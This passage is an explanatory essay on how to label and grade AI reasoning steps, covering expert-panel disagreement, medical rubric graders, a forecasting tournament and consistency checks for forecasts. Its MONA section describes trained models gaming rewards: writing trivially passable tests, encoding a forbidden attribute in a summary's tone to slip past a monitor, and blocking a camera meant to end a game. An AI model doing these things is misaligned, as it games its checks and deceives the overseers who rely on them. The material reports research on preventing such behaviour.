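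If a doctor overlooks a line in the file, the label should not include that error. A developer can find such errors by asking the same doctor the same question a few weeks later. If the answers differ at random, the developer can average them or give that doctor less weight.

Ambiguous wording can make doctors give different answers even when they agree about the patient. Fournier and colleagues suggest describing −1 as "unlikely", +1 as "more likely" and +2 as "very likely", which mixes how much a probability changes with how high it ends up. Suppose a finding raises the probability of a clot from 1% to 10%. One doctor might choose +2 because the odds have risen elevenfold, while another chooses −1 because a clot is still unlikely. The developer should discard both votes and rewrite the question, ideally to ask for a probability before and after the finding. But if the evidence itself is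 ambiguous, such as a hazy X-ray in which some radiologists see pneumonia and others see an old scar, the label should keep the disagreement.

Missing information also needs two treatments. Sometimes the information exists but the experts don't have it. In *Does clinical decision support system promote expert consensus for appropriate imaging referrals?*, four experts rated whether CT scans were appropriate, and their agreement rose from 19.5% to 37.7% after they consulted a guideline tool. The tool may have supplied facts they lacked or just drawn them toward its recommendations. If a model has access to the same guideline, its graders should have it too.

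At other times nobody has the information yet. Of the 217 disputed cases in AcuityBench, 133 came from patients' posts on a Reddit forum, and the physicians had to guess at what the posts left out because they could not ask the patients anything. In such cases, the probability label should stay uncertain, and a separate label should reward the model for asking for the missing information. The panel should not see later test results or the outcome, even though seeing them would produce more agreement.

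It is hard to tell from votes alone whether experts differ in values or in skill. *Clinician consensus on "Inappropriate" presentations to the Emergency Department* describes 136 visits on which two reviewers had already disagreed. A general practitioner called 9% of them inappropriate, a nurse 11%, and three emergency consultants 32%, 40% and 51%. The average, about 29%, would not represent any of their views. All five read the same files, but they may have had different ideas of what an emergency department is for.

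For a diagnosis, developers can ask experts about the facts and the values separately. Two doctors may both give the woman a 75% chance of a clot, yet one would treat her now and the other would order a scan first, because they weigh the risks of treatment differently. Their shared 75% is a good label for the probability. For the choice, developers can specify a treatment threshold, such as the 80% that Jaeschke and colleagues suggest, and grade the model against it. Where people reasonably prefer different thresholds, the label can include one answer for each.

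### Working out which experts are reliable

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating experts' error rates without an answer key. They assumed that each question has one true answer and that each expert has a fixed tendency to make particular mistakes. If π_k is how common answer k is, and θ_j(v | k) is the probability that expert j votes v when k is true, then

P(k is true | all votes) ∝ π_k × θ_1(v_1 | k) × θ_2(v_2 | k) × …

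This method applies the Bayes' rule calculation from the lung-clot example, treating each expert's vote as a finding. The developer doesn't know the error rates at first, so the method first treats the majority answers as true and estimates each expert's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to recalculate which answers are probably true, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

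Suppose three radiologists look for a patch on an X-ray, and half of such X-rays have one. The method estimates that the first is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. If the first sees a patch and the others don't, the odds that it is there are

(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) : (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 4 : 1,

or 80%, even though the majority says no.

The method suits a question like this one because the patch is either there or not, but it handles real differences of opinion badly. Suppose 100 doctors split 60 to 40 between two readings of an ambiguous file, and the method assigns each doctor a 60% chance of choosing the "true" one. The odds for the majority reading are then 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, which is near certainty. A soft label would keep the 60–40 split.

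Multiplying the experts' votes also assumes that they make mistakes independently, which may not hold for doctors who learned from the same textbook. If three doctors share a mistaken belief and a fourth doesn't, the method will probably rate the fourth as unreliable. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* used language models as the panel, which is cheaper but may make this worse, because models trained on similar text are likely to share mistakes. Developers can reduce the problem by including some cases with known answers and estimating the error rates from those.

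### What agreement with a panel measures

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, concluded that nobody should recommend the script concordance test's usual scoring method. They found logical inconsistencies in how it awards credit. For instance, if four doctors chose −1, four chose +1 and two chose 0, the test would give full credit both for saying that a finding makes a clot less likely and for saying the opposite.

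They also found that answers at the ends of the scale earn less credit on average, so examinees can raise their scores just by avoiding −2 and +2. In the test they reanalysed, which had a panel of only eight doctors, someone who marked 0 on every question would have outscored most examinees. On three other tests, with panels of at least 15, marking 0 throughout gave a score between 0.7 and 2.2 standard deviations below the average examinee's, but still better than random guessing. Test writers can make this strategy less effective by using fewer questions whose most popular answer is 0.

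This matters for the results on overconfident models. Some of the gap between reasoning models and doctors may come from a preference for strong answers, which the scoring penalizes even when the reasoning is sound. McCoy and colleagues' finding that models choose extreme answers too often doesn't depend on the credits, but it does depend on models and doctors using "+2" in the same way. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* notes that even expert panels can misunderstand the five-point scale, and that Lineberry and colleagues recommend three points instead. Three points would avoid some confusion but would not record the size of the update, which a step label needs. Asking for probabilities records the size and gives the extremes a definite meaning.

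Lineberry and colleagues also complained that studies of the test's reliability had mostly ignored how much scores depend on the choice of panel. A later experiment, *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, measured this with 985 students. Their median score was 69.1 when 20 residents formed the panel, 67.1 with 20 less experienced physicians and 65.4 with 20 experienced ones. With panels of ten, the gap between the two groups of physicians grew to 5.2 points.

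Defenders of the test point out that scores rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 and 105 students averaged 64.9. This 5.5-point difference is about as large as the effect of changing the panel. The choice of panel matters little when a developer compares two models on the same panel, since it will probably move both scores in the same direction. It matters more when someone compares a model's score with doctors' scores from another panel.

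We would also expect scores to rise if doctors gradually picked up their profession's habits, good and bad. Users of the test sometimes acknowledge this limit. The 2026 study *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, describes its scores as agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an outside standard.

### When the model is better than the panel

A panel can agree on a wrong answer, and a model that answers correctly then loses credit. This may already be happening in diagnosis. According to the medical reference service epocrates, a 2026 study in *Science* found that an OpenAI o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of difficult diagnostic tasks. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of 143 published cases. Mehandru and colleagues identify the model as o1-preview, which scored 58.2% on McCoy and colleagues' script concordance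 questions, below the attending physicians. The model may be good at finding diagnoses but bad at weighing single findings, or the panels may have marked it down for some judgments that were better than their own. The script concordance scores can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't record which patients had which disease.

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) looked for panel errors. Pairs of specialists agreed on diagnoses for 300 patients at a public hospital in Johannesburg. The most senior panels then reviewed the 20 cases in which the specialists and a group of language models disagreed most. The researchers report that these reviews favoured the models over the original panels. The senior doctors saw both sets of diagnoses, so a persuasive answer could have swayed them, and their verdict was another expert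 opinion, not a confirmed result. Twenty cases chosen for extreme disagreement also can't establish how often panels are wrong in general, but they are enough to make it risky to treat a panel's consensus as the truth.

How much a panel's error matters depends on the alternative to using the panel. Suppose the evidence after the woman's X-ray supports a 30% chance of a clot, but the panel's average is 35%. A model that outputs 30% gets a penalty of (0.30 − 0.35)² = 0.0025, while a model that outputs 35% gets none. Training would therefore move the first model's estimate away from the correct 30% and toward 35%.

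Outcomes would not have this bias, but they would be far noisier. If a developer estimated the probability from n similar patients, the average squared error would be 0.3 × 0.7/n. A panel that is wrong by 5 percentage points has a squared error of 0.0025, which the developer would need 84 resolved cases to match. If the panel is wrong by 20 points, about five cases are enough. Panel labels are therefore most useful for unusual patients and rare events, and least useful where a hospital has thousands of similar records or the model is already more accurate than the doctors.

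A model trained on a panel can still become better than any single member, because individual doctors' mistakes tend to cancel when many contribute labels. Mistakes the doctors share remain. To find them, developers can take all the cases where the panel's average estimate was near 35% and check how many patients had a clot. If only 30% did, they can lower the labels to match. This corrects a general tendency to overestimate the chance of a clot, but not an error confined to, say, pregnant patients, unless the developers check that group separately.

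Researchers can also use outcomes to study how models update. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave eight open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients in stages. At each stage, the model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. When a model had access to its previous estimate, its main set of errors grew more often than it shrank. For Qwen3-8B, the model they studied most closely, the gap between forecast and outcome widened in 46% of cases and narrowed in 30%.

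That comparison overstates the damage, because the plain gap is not a proper score. The Brier score rose only from 0.281 to 0.284, and both are worse than the 0.25 the model would have received by always saying 50%. In a more informative experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's current data the same and changed only the previous estimate shown to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. The researchers had chosen the previous estimate themselves, so it did not summarise evidence the model could no longer see. If it had, some influence would have been reasonable.

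A script concordance question would probably miss this fault because it measures how one finding affects a hypothesis without varying the model's earlier opinion. Developers could add pairs of questions that differ only in that opinion and ask the panel how much it should matter. Hospitals could then check the panel's answers against what happened to the patients. Policy analysts would rarely have enough resolved cases for that check, so a belief shared by every economist on a panel could enter the labels unnoticed.

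## Grading steps against written standards of good reasoning

Many professions write down what good reasoning looks like, so a developer can also grade a step by whether it meets a written standard. US intelligence agencies adopted such standards after the 9/11 attacks and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons. Analysts must describe how credible their sources are, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. A developer could check a model's analysis of a new tax against those standards as soon as the model writes it.

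Graders can't require proof for steps that involve judgment. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, instead ask whether each inference is clinically defensible given the evidence available at that point. For the woman with the suspected lung clot, an estimate of 30% after the X-ray would pass regardless of what the scan later showed. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters agree about which inferences are defensible.

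### From a principle to a label

"Consider alternative explanations" is too vague to grade consistently, so developers split it into narrower criteria. For the woman, one criterion might be that the model names another condition that could explain her breathlessness, and another might be that it names a finding that would distinguish that condition from a clot. The developer then decides which criteria apply to each step, since a step that only orders a blood test shouldn't lose marks for failing to compare diagnoses. A person or a language model marks each applicable criterion as met or unmet, and the developer combines the marks into a step label.

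Splitting broad standards into narrower criteria usually makes the marks more consistent. *RubricsTree* (2026), which covers AI health assistants, compared automated graders with a panel of six experts. Agreement (kappa) rose from 0.43 with broad principles to 0.79 with yes/no criteria. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) had two actors play the same patients and found that narrow, case-specific items gave more reproducible results than several of the broad ratings.

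A narrow criterion covers only what its writer thought of, though. A response that included pneumonia and the scan that would settle the matter would meet both criteria above, even if it then gave a 95% chance of a clot.

### Training a model on the five parts of evidence-based medicine

In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used written criteria to train models that search a medical library before answering exam questions. They took their standard from evidence-based medicine, which divides a clinical decision into five parts.

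| Part | What the criteria check | Where they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The model states a specific clinical question and picks out the decisive findings | First step |
| Acquire | The search targets a fact the model needs and keeps details such as the patient's age | Every search |
| Appraise | The model reports passages accurately and notices conflicts or gaps | Steps that follow search results |
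| Apply | The model checks that the evidence fits this patient | Steps that follow search results |
| Assess | The model admits uncertainty, rechecks early guesses and weighs tradeoffs | Final answer |

The team designed the initial criteria with clinicians and tested 26 of them on 300 examples of reasoning. It merged criteria whose marks were strongly correlated, rewrote those that rarely applied, and removed any that the examples met more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. Fifteen remained, and a medical expert made the final edits. Removing criteria that almost every example fails makes statistical sense because they hardly distinguish between examples, but it could discard an important safety check that current models never perform.

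During training, the model attempts each question eight times, and a second language model marks every step. The method then compares steps taken in similar situations. The eight first steps on a question form one group, and later steps are grouped together if the model had just read similar search results. For each criterion, a step's score is its mark minus the group's average. If six of the eight first steps identify the decisive finding, those six score 0.25 each and the other two score −0.75 each. If all eight identify it, they all score 0.

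These differences combine into a step score r, and the training signal for the step is

A = A_outcome + 0.05 × (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

A_outcome compares whole attempts by whether their final answers were right. The criteria have a small weight, but when all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, A_outcome is zero and only the criteria distinguish good steps from bad ones.

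The researchers trained two small models and tested them on seven sets of medical questions.

| Training reward | Accuracy, 1.7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy, 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (search only) | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Correct answers | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Correct answers, plus criteria scored over the whole attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Correct answers, plus criteria scored step by step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

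The criteria barely helped until the team applied them to individual steps. When the whole attempt is scored, the score for an opening search depends on how well the model later reads the results, so the model learns little about how to search.

The advantage shrank when the models first learned to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Models trained with step-by-step criteria then scored only 1.1 and 2.1 points higher than those trained for correct answers alone. Imitation may have already taught the models some of the habits the criteria teach.

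The models also met more of the criteria. For the larger one, the score for acquiring evidence rose from 30 to 54 out of 100, and the score for assessing the final decision rose from 9 to 19. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy results, because the models had trained on those criteria and some of them reward particular wording. The uncertainty criterion requires an explicit hedge when the evidence is weak, but doesn't measure whether the hedge is too strong or too weak. Another requires the model to name a tempting diagnosis, find a clue against it and switch to a better one. A model that had the right diagnosis from the start can meet that criterion only by pretending it first favored a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims.

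Every trained version also received a reward for correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show what the criteria would achieve alone. A developer would have to use them alone for a thirty-year forecast.

### Finding planted errors in clinical reasoning

Criteria can also define what a step grader should catch. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 kinds of wrong clinical step. Some would be wrong in any field, such as contradicting an earlier step or arguing in a circle. Others matter especially in medicine, such as skipping a safety check, ignoring the patient's circumstances, dropping a possible diagnosis too soon or inventing a test result. In one example, the reasoning includes an invented blood test result and relies on it in two later steps, but outcome supervision would reward all of it because the final answer names the right tumour.

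The team built the benchmark by having language models plant errors in sound reasoning on questions from seven medical collections. A program compared the original and corrupted versions to confirm which steps had changed, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. A different physician checked nearly every review. The test set has 113,910 step labels across 6,500 questions, each with a sound and a corrupted solution.

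Two physicians independently judged whether each step in a sample of 5,763 was wrong, and they agreed 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.69. That agreement is fairly good, but the final labels probably make clinical reasoning look more clear-cut than it is. When a physician corrected a label, the team kept the correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. The team discarded 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate questions because their corrections failed this vote, and those questions may well have included the hardest judgments.

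The researchers then tested 20 language models as graders, plus Qwen3-8B, a small model they had trained on 6,870 separate questions. The table gives results for the corrupted solutions.

| Grader | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark | 75.7% | 95.2% |

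QwQ-32B caught the most errors of these four because it called almost everything an error. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score among the untrained graders but rejected a quarter of the correct steps, so a model learning from it would often get marked down for sound reasoning. The trained grader was much better at accepting correct steps and raised a false alarm on only 2.0% of the fully sound solutions. Without the physicians' review, the share of sound solutions with a false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6% on average over three training runs, and the grader caught fewer errors.

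The trained grader found 97.5% of altered numbers but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisite steps. An altered number appears in the text, but detecting an omission requires working out what should have been there. Keeping the training questions with missing safety checks, instead of removing them, raised detection of that error by 20 points but also slightly increased false alarms.

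Finding planted errors was only modestly useful for choosing answers. When three other models each wrote 64 solutions to every question, picking the solution the grader rated highest did worse than a majority vote in five of six tests. Weighting the votes by the grader's scores beat the plain vote every time, but by at most 1.1 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the errors models make on their own may differ from the planted ones. The benchmark's yes/no labels also can't show how far off a probability is.

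### Raters agree least about judgment

Experts applying the same written standard don't always give the same marks. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three clinical experts grade 108 AI responses about patients with a cancer of the upper throat, using criteria based only on the evidence available when each decision was due. Pairs of experts gave the same mark 84.0% of the time overall, but only 69.3% when judging the patient's current state or whether the evidence was sufficient. A language model acting as judge matched the experts on 80.1% of marks overall and 69.0% of marks for those two kinds of judgment.

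Part of this gap comes from the scale, because the harder criteria allowed four marks and some of the others only two. But experts reached about 78% agreement on two other groups of criteria with four marks, so judging whether evidence is sufficient does seem harder. *ClinConsensus* (2026) found a similar problem. Two groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions about whether answers met a criterion, and trouble often arose over plausible answers that didn't state an emergency threshold or a follow-up plan.

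A model judge's reliability also depends on whom the developer compares it with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), response rankings based on rubrics written by a language model eventually matched clinicians' rankings about as closely as the clinicians' rankings matched one another, partly because agreement among the clinicians had fallen to a median rank correlation of about 0.4.

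*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested the US intelligence standards, which apply to analysis closer to policy. Fifteen people with research training in the humanities rated 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a detailed rubric with eight criteria. Although they had practiced together for two hours, the reliability of a single rater's score was only 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.61, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90. With three raters, dropping the criterion about charts and other visuals improved reliability almost as much as doubling the number of raters.

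Professional analysts might agree more, although Marcoci and colleagues expect real problems to be harder to rate than invented ones. The practical lesson for developers is to average several marks per step. But even perfect agreement between raters wouldn't show that reports with high marks reach more accurate conclusions.

### A forecasting tournament that graded people's reasoning

Intelligence agencies have argued for years about whether to judge analysts by their reasoning or their results. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, set out both sides. People who favour judging the process say it is unfair and demoralising to blame analysts for bad luck. A sound warning can look wrong because a government acted on it. People also game results. Heinz managers who earned bonuses for rising profits met their targets by changing when they shipped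 goods, at a cost to the company.

Critics of process rules warn that following them becomes a ritual, and that analysts may spend their effort trying to look rigorous to their superiors instead of understanding the world.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested the two approaches during a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to answer for their process, their outcomes or both. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams. From August 2014 to June 2015, participants could forecast 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and revise their probabilities at any time.

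Everyone first took a 90-minute course. It taught them to look for similar past events, update forecasts as news arrived, learn from mistakes and consider the goals and limits of powerful people. Forecasters accountable for outcomes then received Brier scores as questions resolved, while those accountable for process received a monthly score out of 100. The hybrid group received both, weighted equally.

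Half of the process score came from behaviour. The researchers chose habits that had predicted accuracy in the previous three years of the tournament: how often people updated each forecast, how many links they put in their explanations, how many news stories they opened and how many substantial comments they wrote. Participants knew roughly how this half worked but not which habits counted.

The other half came from peers. Trained forecasters from outside the experiment read the written reasons without seeing the author's name or probability. They rated the reasons from 1 to 5, based on how useful they were and how well they applied the course's guidelines. Each explanation received about 11 ratings on average.

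Chang and colleagues compared the groups by averaging the forecasts within each one and scoring the resulting crowd forecast. The results below use the Brier scale from 0 to 2, where always answering 50% on yes/no questions scores 0.5.

| What people answered for | Brier score of the crowd forecast |
|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Outcomes | 0.277 |

People held accountable for outcomes produced the best crowd forecast, and their lead was larger on questions that appeared late in the tournament. The gap was smaller between individuals, with the average process forecaster scoring only 0.018 worse than the average outcome forecaster. People in the hybrid group did about as well as those held accountable for outcomes alone.

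Process forecasters seem to have been only slightly worse individually but much worse as a crowd, probably because their forecasts were more alike. A crowd's Brier score equals its members' average score minus a term for how much their forecasts differ, because varied errors partly cancel. The inference about similarity is tentative because the researchers calculated the two gaps differently. But it fits their explanation that people who are held accountable for their process conform to the guidelines when changing conditions require them to experiment.

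Process accountability did improve knowledge sharing. Explanations led other forecasters to change their forecasts 10.6% of the time when the writer was accountable for process, 9.9% when the writer was accountable for both process and outcomes, and 8.2% when the writer was accountable only for outcomes. Those changes improved accuracy in 85% of cases, and the average improvement was about the same for all three groups. Writers accountable for process were therefore more persuasive without being more misleading, which would be valuable in an AI system whose reasoning people have to check.

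### Why good habits may not survive being rewarded

The tournament gives strong reason for caution about training a model only on written standards. The guidelines had evidence behind them, since the course had improved accuracy in earlier years and the researchers had chosen the four behavioural measures because they predicted accuracy. Rewarding them still produced worse forecasts than rewarding results.

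A measure can predict accuracy without causing it. People who often update their forecasts may do so because they follow the news closely, and paying people to update won't necessarily make them read more carefully. In all three groups, people who reported using the guidelines more were also more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to follow the guidelines, was the least accurate, so guideline use may partly have been a sign of a good forecaster.

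Deliberate gaming probably explains little of the result, because participants didn't know exactly which habits counted. But a model in training wouldn't need to know, because if links raised its score, reinforcement learning would make it add more of them over thousands of attempts, whether or not they helped.

The result also doesn't settle whether step-level feedback works. Chang and colleagues tested only one version of process accountability, and they say more detailed feedback might have worked better. Forecasters couldn't tell from a monthly total which inference was weak, whereas FaithMed's criteria worked much better when the team applied them step by step. The tournament also had more than 130 clearly resolved questions in under a year, which made it far better suited to learning from outcomes than a thirty-year forecast would be.

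Process accountability may still be much better than none. A separate group with no accountability had a crowd score of 0.411. But that group had no training, and Chang and colleagues caution that they didn't assign people to it randomly. The hybrid group's results are more encouraging for developers who have some resolved questions, because adding accountability for outcomes recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept most of the gain in persuasiveness.

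### Approving a step before anyone knows the result

An overseer can judge a step by where it is likely to lead instead of whether it followed a rule. For example, a senior doctor might approve the woman's heart ultrasound before anyone has seen the scan, because it could change her treatment. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method around this kind of approval. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, because the training is short-sighted but uses approval from a far-sighted overseer.

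Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action at step t to maximise the rewards from that step onward:

r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here γ is the discount for delay. MONA instead maximises

r_t + a_t,

where a_t is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Later rewards never flow back to earlier steps.

An early step can corrupt a later evaluation. Suppose a model first chooses how to measure a tax's success and then writes the assessment. If the final grade for the assessment also affects the reward for choosing the measure, the model can learn to choose one that any tax would satisfy. Under MONA, the reward for that choice depends only on the overseer's judgment of it at the time.

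Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested MONA in three artificial settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. A judge rewarded tests that were valid and correct, but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

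In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan based on the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One Welsh applicant earned about $350 more a year than she spent, and the summary presented her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary described her as having "very little disposable income". The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

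The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and score with both, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended.

The approval has to be based on a prediction, not a result. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's rating of each summary with the result when a frozen model used the summary to make the loan decision. The hidden signals returned, because summaries that leaked nationality led to better-scoring decisions. The rollout labels common in mathematics have the same weakness, and so does crediting a search with the gains that follow it.

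A model trained with approval in foresight can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. The model can also still fool the overseer within a single step, for example with a persuasive but weak argument. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA mainly for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate, and didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

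Their overseers also had fairly easy tasks, such as checking that a test was valid or that a summary left out nationality. Predicting which line of research will improve a tax forecast is much harder. The grid experiment is somewhat reassuring because the agent could still behave well when the researchers added a lot of random error to the approval. But the noisier the approval, the further ahead the agent had to plan for itself, and planning further ahead led agents to block the camera.

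## Labels for questions whose outcome never arrives

Suppose a city wants to know whether a congestion charge, a fee for driving into its centre, would cut traffic by at least 10% over ten years. Even a developer who waited ten years would never learn the answer, because nobody can observe the city's traffic over that period both with and without the charge.

### Substitutes that do resolve

Forecasters can break the question into narrower ones. Some of these are conditional questions about what will happen if another event occurs first, and forecasters get no score on them if it doesn't.

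| Question | When it resolves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Will the council introduce the charge within two years? | Within two years | Whether the charge works |
| If it does, will traffic fall by 10% in the first year? | After the first year, if the charge goes ahead | Whether the fall lasts |
| If it does, will traffic be 10% lower after ten years? | After ten years, if the charge goes ahead | What would have happened without the charge |
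| If it doesn't, will traffic be 10% lower after ten years? | After ten years, if the council rejects the charge | What the charge would have done |
| Would the charge itself cut traffic by 10% over ten years? | Never | Nothing, since this is the original question |

A developer can apply a proper scoring rule to any of the first four questions that resolve. Subtracting the fourth answer from the third doesn't necessarily give the effect of the charge, because councils don't decide at random whether to introduce one. Suppose the charge has no effect, and traffic depends only on whether the city gets a new metro line, which has a 50% chance. With the metro, the council introduces the charge 80% of the time and traffic falls 60% of the time. Without it, both figures are 20%. The chance of a fall is then 52% if the council introduces the charge and 28% if it doesn't. Both conditional forecasts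 are correct, but the metro accounts for the whole gap. Asking separately about the cases with and without the metro would fix this, but a developer can only do that for influences somebody has thought to list.

The first-year question has a different drawback because it tests only part of the ten-year forecast. Suppose the charge goes ahead, and a model gives an 80% chance that traffic will fall in the first year. It also gives a 70% chance that traffic will be lower after ten years if it falls in the first year, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall ten-year probability should be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58%. First-year traffic counts test only the 80%. If the evidence supported a 40% chance of lower traffic after ten years given a first-year fall, instead of 70%, the overall figure should be 34%, and no first-year result would expose the mistake.

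### Probabilities that have to fit together

The same arithmetic provides a test that needs no outcome. If the model gives 70% when asked directly about the ten-year fall, its four probabilities are inconsistent, and at least one must be wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr ran tests of this kind on language models in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). For instance, the probability that women will hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035 and the probability that they won't must add up to 100%, and rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast.

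One way to measure a contradiction in the model's probabilities is to calculate how much a trader could be certain to win by betting against it. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Suppose the model will buy or sell bets at the prices its probabilities imply. The trader sells it a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if traffic is lower after ten years. The trader also buys 0.6 of a ticket that pays $1 if traffic falls in the first year, at the model's price of 80 cents per full ticket. After the first-year count, the trader buys back the ten-year ticket at the model's new price, which is 70 cents if traffic fell and 10 cents if it didn't.

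| Trader's gain, in cents | Traffic falls in the first year | Traffic doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the ten-year ticket and buying it back | 70 − 70 = 0 | 70 − 10 = +60 |
| Betting on a first-year fall | 0.6 × (100 − 80) = +12 | −0.6 × 80 = −48 |
| Total | +12 | +12 |

The trader wins 12 cents either way, which is the gap between 70% and 58%. A program can calculate the loss as soon as the model states its probabilities, without anyone placing the bets or waiting for the traffic count. Bigger bets would win more, so researchers need a common scale. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) limits how much the bettor can owe and shows that the largest certain loss is then D/(1 + D) of the bettor's starting wealth, where D is the gap. Here that is 0.12/1.12, or about 11%.

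When two forecasts contradict each other, you can't tell from the contradiction alone which one is wrong. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that traffic will fall by at least 10% and a 50% chance that it will fall by at least 20%. These can't both be right, since any fall of at least 20% is also a fall of at least 10%. The smallest change that makes them consistent sets both to 45%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use the same numbers in an election example to show that if the right probabilities were 40% and 30%, this change would make the correct 40% forecast wrong.

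The repair still reduces the total squared error, from 0.04 to 0.025. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) builds on an older proof that the smallest repair to a contradictory set of forecasts always improves its total Brier score, whatever the outcome. That guarantee is less helpful to a city that cares about only one of the forecasts. It also doesn't apply to forecasts that are consistent with each other but all wrong.

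### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether coherence predicts accuracy. The researchers ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight language models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, using questions that resolved between May and August 2024. Forecasters that contradicted themselves more had worse Brier scores. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of contradiction.

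Some checks were much more informative about the Brier score than others. The multiplication check, one of the best, tested whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, equals the probability of both. Its correlation with the Brier score was between 0.69 and 0.92. The check that the probabilities of opposites add up to 100% had a correlation of at least 0.60 on questions from forecasting websites, but a negative one on questions that the team generated from news articles. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the check on opposites but fails the multiplication check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may partly explain the difference between the two checks.

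Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models also tend to be more coherent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the Brier scores at only 0.38 and 0.55 on the two sets of questions, so the best checks probably measure more than general ability. But when the team automatically repaired a forecaster's contradictions, the forecaster became more coherent on the repaired checks. It did not do better on the other checks or become reliably more accurate. Like the habits rewarded in the forecasting tournament, coherence may accompany good forecasting without causing it.

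Researchers disagree about how coherent newer models are. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, judged that most models handle nested and mutually exclusive questions reliably. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found substantial incoherence in forecasts about stock returns, especially when the events had richer logical relationships. Adding irrelevant details could increase the incoherence tenfold. Yuan and colleagues found incoherence even in a simple case. When they asked their GPT-5.1 forecaster separately about an event and its opposite, the sum of the two probabilities typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points.

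### When reasoning hardens the first view

A related check follows one belief over time. A justified probability has no predictable direction of change, so a model's starting belief shouldn't help anyone predict which way further reasoning will move it. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure whether it does. They record a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning on many questions, then fit a straight line:

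change in belief = M × starting belief + constant.

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, high starting beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% rises 6 percentage points more on average than one that starts at 20%.

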